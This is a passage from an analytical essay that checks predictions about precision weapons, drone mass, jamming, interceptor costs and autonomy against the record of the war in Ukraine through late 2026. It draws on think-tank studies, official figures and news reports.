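That shows that two armies with guided weapons could still depend on massed fire. It does not show that precision failed to spread, since most American munitions in the Gulf War were unguided too. Russia has fitted ordinary bombs with kits that let them glide to their targets, and Welsch reports that bombs with the newest kits can reach as far as 150 kilometres behind the front.

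Electronic warfare caused a more basic problem by making some guided weapons miss. In an endnote, Work and Brimley listed the American Excalibur, a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, among the guided weapons then spreading through modern armies. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

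This qualifies one of the report's central ideas, that guided weapons have "accuracy independent of range". Excalibur carries no sensor to find its target and flies to a set of coordinates. While it receives satellite signals, it knows its position to within a few metres however far it has flown. If jamming drowns out the signals, it has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and small errors in those sensors build up. Suppose that a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount *b*. After *t* seconds, the error in position is roughly

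½*bt*².

If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A longer shot usually means a longer flight without a signal, so accuracy again falls with range.

A weapon that homes on its target can avoid this jamming, and Russia's newer Geran-4 drones carry cameras and can track a target on their own in the last part of the flight. Russia has also improved its antennas. According to CSIS, Gerans went from four antenna elements in 2023 to sixteen in 2025 as Ukrainian jamming improved. An antenna with several elements can cancel interference from one fewer direction than it has elements, so four elements can deal with three jammers. Even so, a Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. According to Welsch, Ukraine has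 also jammed the Kinzhal, one of Russia's most advanced ballistic missiles, and made it miss by a wide margin.

The report anticipated jamming as a threat to the link between a drone and its operator. It discussed much less the jamming of navigation in guided munitions, the weapons at the center of its historical account. In practice, an army can lose precision within weeks and has to keep working to restore it.

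### The cost of stopping a drone

In the report's example for claim 2, a defender uses two interceptors against each incoming missile, and the pair costs $20 million to $30 million. Work and Brimley gave no price for the missile, so their example has no cost-exchange ratio.

In the war in Ukraine, a Shahed attack drone costs Russia as little as $35,000, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), and as much as $50,000, according to Just Security. A Patriot interceptor missile costs $3.9 million. Ukraine also has interceptor drones that chase and destroy Shaheds. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, said these cost up to $3,000 on average.

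| What the defender uses on one drone | Cost | Ratio if the drone costs $35,000 | Ratio if it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot interceptors | $7.8 million | 223 | 156 |
| One Patriot interceptor | $3.9 million | 111 | 78 |
| Four interceptor drones | $12,000 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| One interceptor drone | $3,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A ratio above 1 means the defender is spending more than the attacker. Misses have little effect on which side spends more. If each interceptor drone has a chance *p* of destroying its target, the defender needs 1/*p* of them on average, and against a $35,000 Shahed the defender still spends less as long as *p* is above 8.6 per cent. Decoys have a slightly larger effect because they are cheaper than strike drones. If a decoy cost $10,000, the mix that Anokhin counted in December 2025 would average about $25,000 a drone, and the ratio for one interceptor drone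 would rise to 0.12. These sums leave out the defender's spending on radars, crews and launchers.

Spending far more to stop a drone than the drone cost can make sense if its target is valuable enough. When the Pentagon proposed selling Qatar its early-warning radar in 2013, it priced the package at $1.1 billion. Spending $7.8 million to stop a $35,000 drone from hitting that radar would be sensible.

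Governments can also run short of interceptors they can afford. If a government uses a Patriot interceptor on a drone, it can't use it on the next ballistic missile, and the replacement is years away. The ratio also doesn't account for how often the defence works. Ukraine stopped about 87 per cent of drones in July 2026, but the rest still hit homes and power stations.

### Cheap interceptors instead of lasers

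Progress has been slow on the lasers, rail guns and high-powered microwaves that Work and Brimley hoped would help the defender. The US Navy stopped work on its rail gun in 2021, but in December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for a new battleship that would carry one. Japan has test-fired a rail gun at sea. Microwaves have done well in trials, and in August 2025 the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single pulse. Lasers are furthest along, and in December 2025 Israel's forces received the first operational Iron Beam, which is meant to shoot down rockets and drones.

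None of these has become a main defence in Ukraine. In October, Ukraine was using F-16 and Mirage fighters, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones against Russia's fastest drones, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026).

Interceptor drones did much of the job that the report had forecast for lasers. By March 2026, Ukraine's air force credited them with a third of the Russian aerial targets it destroyed. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv in February. According to Hvozdiar, a single model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds by late April. This counts against the report under the test for claim 2, because a fairly simple machine made defence cheaper than attack without electric weapons.

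Russia responded with faster drones. The Geran-4 has a jet engine and can reach about 310 miles per hour, which Welsch estimates is roughly three times as fast as the propeller version. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the time a mobile gun team has to react can fall from about a minute to six seconds against the faster drones. Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched more than 2,800 jet drones in August and that it was stopping about 60 per cent of them, compared with 90 to 95 per cent of propeller drones, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). The overall share of drones stopped fell from 92 per cent in May to 83 per cent in August, by the Shahed Tracker project's count in the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Sep. 3–7, 2026* (2026).

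Ukraine's defences have since partly recovered. In the last full week of November, its General Staff claimed to have shot down 77 per cent of jet drones and 91 per cent of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). By Vivdych's count, 255 jet drones and about 70 others got through. Those figures imply that Russia launched around 1,100 jet drones and fewer than 800 older ones, so jet drones now make up most of the attack. They are also harder to build and need expensive Chinese engines. Ukraine's cheap interceptors seem to have forced Russia to pay more for each drone, as a good defence should, but the price advantage could shift again.

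The report's pessimism about defense still looks right for ballistic missiles. Interceptor drones are far too slow to catch them, and Park saw "no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD". Firing two interceptors at each of the 123 ballistic missiles Russia launched in July would have required 246 Patriots, about two-fifths of the 620 Lockheed Martin delivered in all of 2025.

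## Did cheap, autonomous drones take over the battlefield in Ukraine?

Patriot batteries and jet-powered Shaheds matter mostly to cities and bases far behind the lines. Soldiers on both sides of the front worry more about the much smaller FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot wearing goggles steers through its onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. According to ISW, both armies began using FPV drones in late 2022 and depended on them by 2023. These drones are the best test of the report's other five claims, which concern mass, commercial technology, control links, swarms and manpower.

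### Millions of drones

Ukrainian drone production grew from about 5,000 a year at seven companies in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones at more than 500 companies by 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. (Molloy calls this a rise of 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold.) Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year. That is well short of 4.5 million, so the production figure may include drones still in storage or unused capacity.

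Russia is probably using drones on a similar scale. It reportedly used 8,836 kamikaze drones in 24 hours in early December and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*). At the December rate, Russia would use about 3.2 million drones a year.

The share of casualties is harder to establish. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute IFRI, estimates that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80 per cent in 2025. Its source is an interview with one Ukrainian drone platoon commander. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) repeated this estimate. Molloy also puts the share of casualties at about 80 per cent, and attributes 60 to 70 per cent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to drones. General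 Syrskyi has put the equipment share at up to 70 per cent, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. These estimates agree closely, perhaps because most of them come from Ukrainian officers.

Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and 25 October 2026, each recorded on video (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). But a video of a hit may not show how badly anyone was hurt. Ukraine's claims about equipment are probably too high as well. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian analysts think drones destroy only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because the Russians recover and repair many of them.

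Even if drones caused only half the share of casualties that Ukrainian officers report, that would still be about 40 per cent, which is enough to confirm claim 3, the return of mass.

### What a hit costs, and when drones cannot fly

The average cost of a successful strike is the price of one drone divided by the share of drones that succeed. The Star puts the price at "several hundred dollars", so $500 is a reasonable figure to use. For the success rate, Forces News (2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that drones hit 107,000 targets in December 2025. Divided by Molloy's 200,000 drones a month, that gives a rate of about 54 per cent, and the cost per strike is

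$500 / 0.535 ≈ $935.

The real rate is probably lower, because Ukraine itself reported the number of targets, that number may include targets hit by larger, reusable bomber drones, and Ukraine may well have used more than 200,000 drones that month. If only one drone in five succeeded, each successful strike would cost $2,500.

Either figure leaves out most of what a strike requires. Crews need pay, training and protection. Scouting drones have to find the target first, and armies lose those in huge numbers too. Ukraine says it shot down 24,000 Russian copter drones in August (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). A strike also often takes more than one hit. Watling found that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable. Fifteen hits at $935 each cost about $14,000, still a small fraction of the price of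 a tank.

Weather is a more serious limit than cost. On 13 November 2026, Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). A Russian attack should have given the pilots more targets, so the 36 per cent fall is probably due to the fog.

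FPV drones also carry too little explosive to destroy well-protected positions. Watling says most of their kills happen within 3 kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, partly because pilots have had to move back from the front for safety. Howitzers and mortars work in fog and under heavy jamming, and their shells can collapse a dugout. Ukraine's better assault units deliberately attack in bad weather, when enemy drone operators see poorly, and rely on artillery for support. Senior officers in drone regiments told Watling that Ukraine uses FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacks other weapons.

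### Hobby drones and Chinese motors

Claim 4, that commercial technology would lead and someone other than the United States might move first, has held up well. In spring 2022 Ukrainian soldiers were spotting Russian columns with the Mavic, a camera drone that the Chinese company DJI sells to consumers. One serviceman told Molloy that his childhood hobby had become a main way of destroying infantry and equipment. Charities such as Come Back Alive raised money for equipment and helped train people to use it. Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers.

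The Ukrainian state still had an important role. It set up an agency called Brave1, which gives grants to more than 2,000 start-ups and small firms and helps them sell to the army. But Kostiuk and colleagues write that the government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce.

Work and Brimley expected any country to be able to buy commercial technology. But both armies depend on Chinese motors, magnets, batteries and chips, and Chinese export restrictions have shown how risky that is. Ukrainian firms now make a replacement for the Chinese Mavic drone, called the Shmavik.

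The United States supplied some of the most important commercial technology, above all the Starlink satellite network, but its own forces were slower to adapt. The Pentagon is now buying drones in quantity, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this is the easy part and that American forces lag in the software to coordinate them. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told senators that Delta connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, while American systems remain fragmented. In May 2026 the Army brought manufacturers together at Fort Carson to get their systems to exchange data. CSIS attributes the difference to method. Ukraine started with what soldiers at the front needed, whereas the Pentagon started with a grand concept and has spent years trying to connect old equipment to it. Ukraine also had the advantage of starting almost from nothing.

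### Jamming and the cable

Claim 5, that satellites and other protected links would ease the danger of jamming, has held up less well. Russia answered Ukraine's first small drones with powerful truck-mounted jammers, and during 2023 both sides developed versions light enough for a soldier to carry. Pilots moved to new frequencies and to digital links that hop between them, and the jammers never covered every frequency. But jamming can still keep radio-controlled FPV drones out of parts of the front. It can also stop an army's own drones, which is another reason Ukrainian assault units turn to artillery when they jam heavily.

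The most effective answer to jamming was a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video. The drone sends out no radio signal, so there is nothing to jam. A Ukrainian developer told Molloy that his company built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Russia was the first to use cable drones widely. A Ukrainian radio expert documented one in March 2024, and Russia increased production that November. By January 2026 both sides' cable drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and some reports now put the longest Russian flights at 65 kilometres.

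The cable has drawbacks. Its spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and handles badly, and the cable catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers brought drones down with shotguns. Near Pokrovsk, so much loose cable covered the ground that it wound round the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped them.

The report was partly right about satellites. In January 2026 Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its drones at scale, which extended the reach of its FPV drones, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Starlink also connects Ukraine's sea drones and many of its ground robots to their operators. But a single company controls Starlink and can restrict where it works. The best protected link for the most common weapon at the front turned out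 to be a physical line, similar to the control wires that anti-tank missiles have trailed since the 1950s.

### How much the drones do for themselves

An army can also escape jamming by making its drones more autonomous. Claim 6 was that this would lead to swarms of drones that coordinate with each other while people set the mission. The term "autonomous drone" covers several quite different kinds of drone, and armies in Ukraine use some far more than others.

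| What the drone does | Use in combat by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Helps to navigate, for example when it loses satellite signals | Routine |
| Homes on a target that a person has picked | Established, but useful mainly against certain targets |
| Finds and selects its own target | Rare |
| Coordinates with other drones as a large swarm | Unproven |

With homing, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Kostiuk and colleagues write that even simple homing software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in troops. Ukrainian drone units told Watling the opposite. One officer said his pilots would never use it while they had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It worked better against air defences, other drones and antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. Both accounts could be right,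 since the software is most useful when jamming would have cut the video anyway.

CSIS contradicts itself on whether any drone picks its own targets. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. It gives no count of V2U attacks, so the evidence supports at most the claim that drones rarely pick their own targets.

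Ukrainian units have flown groups of three to eight drones against a single objective, and tests suggest that larger groups are feasible. It is unclear how much of the coordination the drones do themselves and how much their crews do. Kostiuk and colleagues describe current practice as limited teaming between people and machines rather than large-scale swarming.

Most drones still need a lot of human attention. In a typical strike, according to CSIS, each drone has its own pilot, another person watches the sensors, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander approves the attack. That makes three to six people for one FPV drone. People in Ukraine mostly still fly the drones themselves, rather than only setting the mission. Claim 6 has so far failed the conditions set for it.

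### The people behind the drones

Ukrainian intelligence estimated at the start of 2026 that Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year, Forces News reported. Even 80,000 would be about nine soldiers for each attack drone Russia used on Katola's day in December. The comparison is crude, because these units also fly scouts and bombers, but it shows that a drone force still needs many people.

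Ground robots have taken over some of the most dangerous jobs. They carried out more than 30,000 missions for Ukraine in October 2026, compared with 7,511 in January, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). These missions include carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Watling describes robots waiting 2 to 5 kilometres behind the forward positions while their drivers sit far to the rear. A two-second video delay would probably crash an FPV drone, but it has little effect on a robot moving at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour.

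Ground robots save lives but don't necessarily save labour. Rescuing one person takes scouting crews, interceptor drones overhead, FPV drones to pin down the enemy, and a crew for the robot, according to Polevyi, a Ukrainian colonel quoted by Euromaidan Press. In 2025, robots also had trouble covering the last stretch to the front, and units typically had two or three for every 30 soldiers. Some robots carry machine guns, but infantry still have to clear trenches and hold them.

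Ukraine's shortage of infantry has hurt it badly. Watling writes that Ukraine used drones to make up for poor recruitment, and that its thin defences allowed Russian soldiers to slip through in groups of two to five. Russia then copied Ukraine's drone tactics, which reduced Ukraine's advantage. His advice to Ukraine includes bringing in many more recruits, which suggests that machines cannot replace them.

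Claim 7 is still partly right. A smaller army has held off a larger one for almost five years, and it would surely have done worse without drones. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, argues that drones give small formations an effect out of proportion to their numbers. But a small country may not gain the same advantage as a small formation if its larger enemy also has drones. In Jones and Daniels, Cohen asks whether uncrewed weapons make a small population less of a disadvantage. In Ukraine they seem to have reduced that disadvantage without removing it. Ukraine is also weak evidence for how much drones would help Singapore or Bahrain, since it had around 40 million people before the invasion and has room to retreat.

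### A new kind of war?

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies land warfare, is the best-known sceptic. He argues that drones extend older patterns of attrition and adaptation, in which a new weapon makes it deadlier to be seen and armies respond by spreading out, digging in and hiding. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, in 2004 he listed six inventions that people had too quickly called revolutionary, including the machine gun, the aeroplane and the atom bomb. The list is a useful warning against hasty judgments, but most of those inventions did eventually change war a great deal.

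Salinas and LeVay (2026), who saw drones as a revolution until 2025, argue in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* that drones thrive in Ukraine because Russia could neither control the air nor coordinate its tanks, infantry and artillery. In their view, an army that could do both would overrun the drone pilots or force them to keep moving. They compare drones with medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the Roman state that had trained disciplined infantry was gone.

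There is some evidence for this. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russian losses reached a record in October 2026 by Ukraine's count, and that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps blamed them partly on rigid orders that kept junior commanders from stopping a failing attack. Watling found that Ukrainian units which combined drones with artillery, jamming, armour and infantry lost about 5 to 10 per cent of their force in successful attacks, while units that did not use these methods lost up to 50 per cent in unsuccessful ones. The figures come from two commanders, and comparing successful attacks with failed ones is bound to make the method look more effective than it is.

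Those who see a new kind of war point to how much the front has changed. In May 2023 Ukraine detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone. In the first 24 days of August 2025 it detected 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front, though Russia has since used more tanks. ISW describes a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, where drones threaten anyone who moves and neither army can mass its forces. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that such changes meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how armies fight. The usual definition requires new ways of fighting and new organisations as well as new technology. Ukraine now has a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, and Russia has copied it.

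The timing slightly supports the sceptics. According to ISW, the front has been largely static since late 2023, but Ukraine did not make FPV drones by the million until 2024. Mass production therefore cannot have caused the stalemate, though it has probably done much to prolong it. It has mostly helped the defender, because the attacker has to cross the kill zone.

Nobody has yet tested Salinas and LeVay's main prediction, that drones would be little more than a deadly nuisance to a well-trained army with control of the air. The Carnegie paper counters that Iran's drones have already caused trouble for American and Gulf forces. But Iran used long-range drones against bases and cities, so those attacks are weak evidence of how FPV drones would fare against a moving army.
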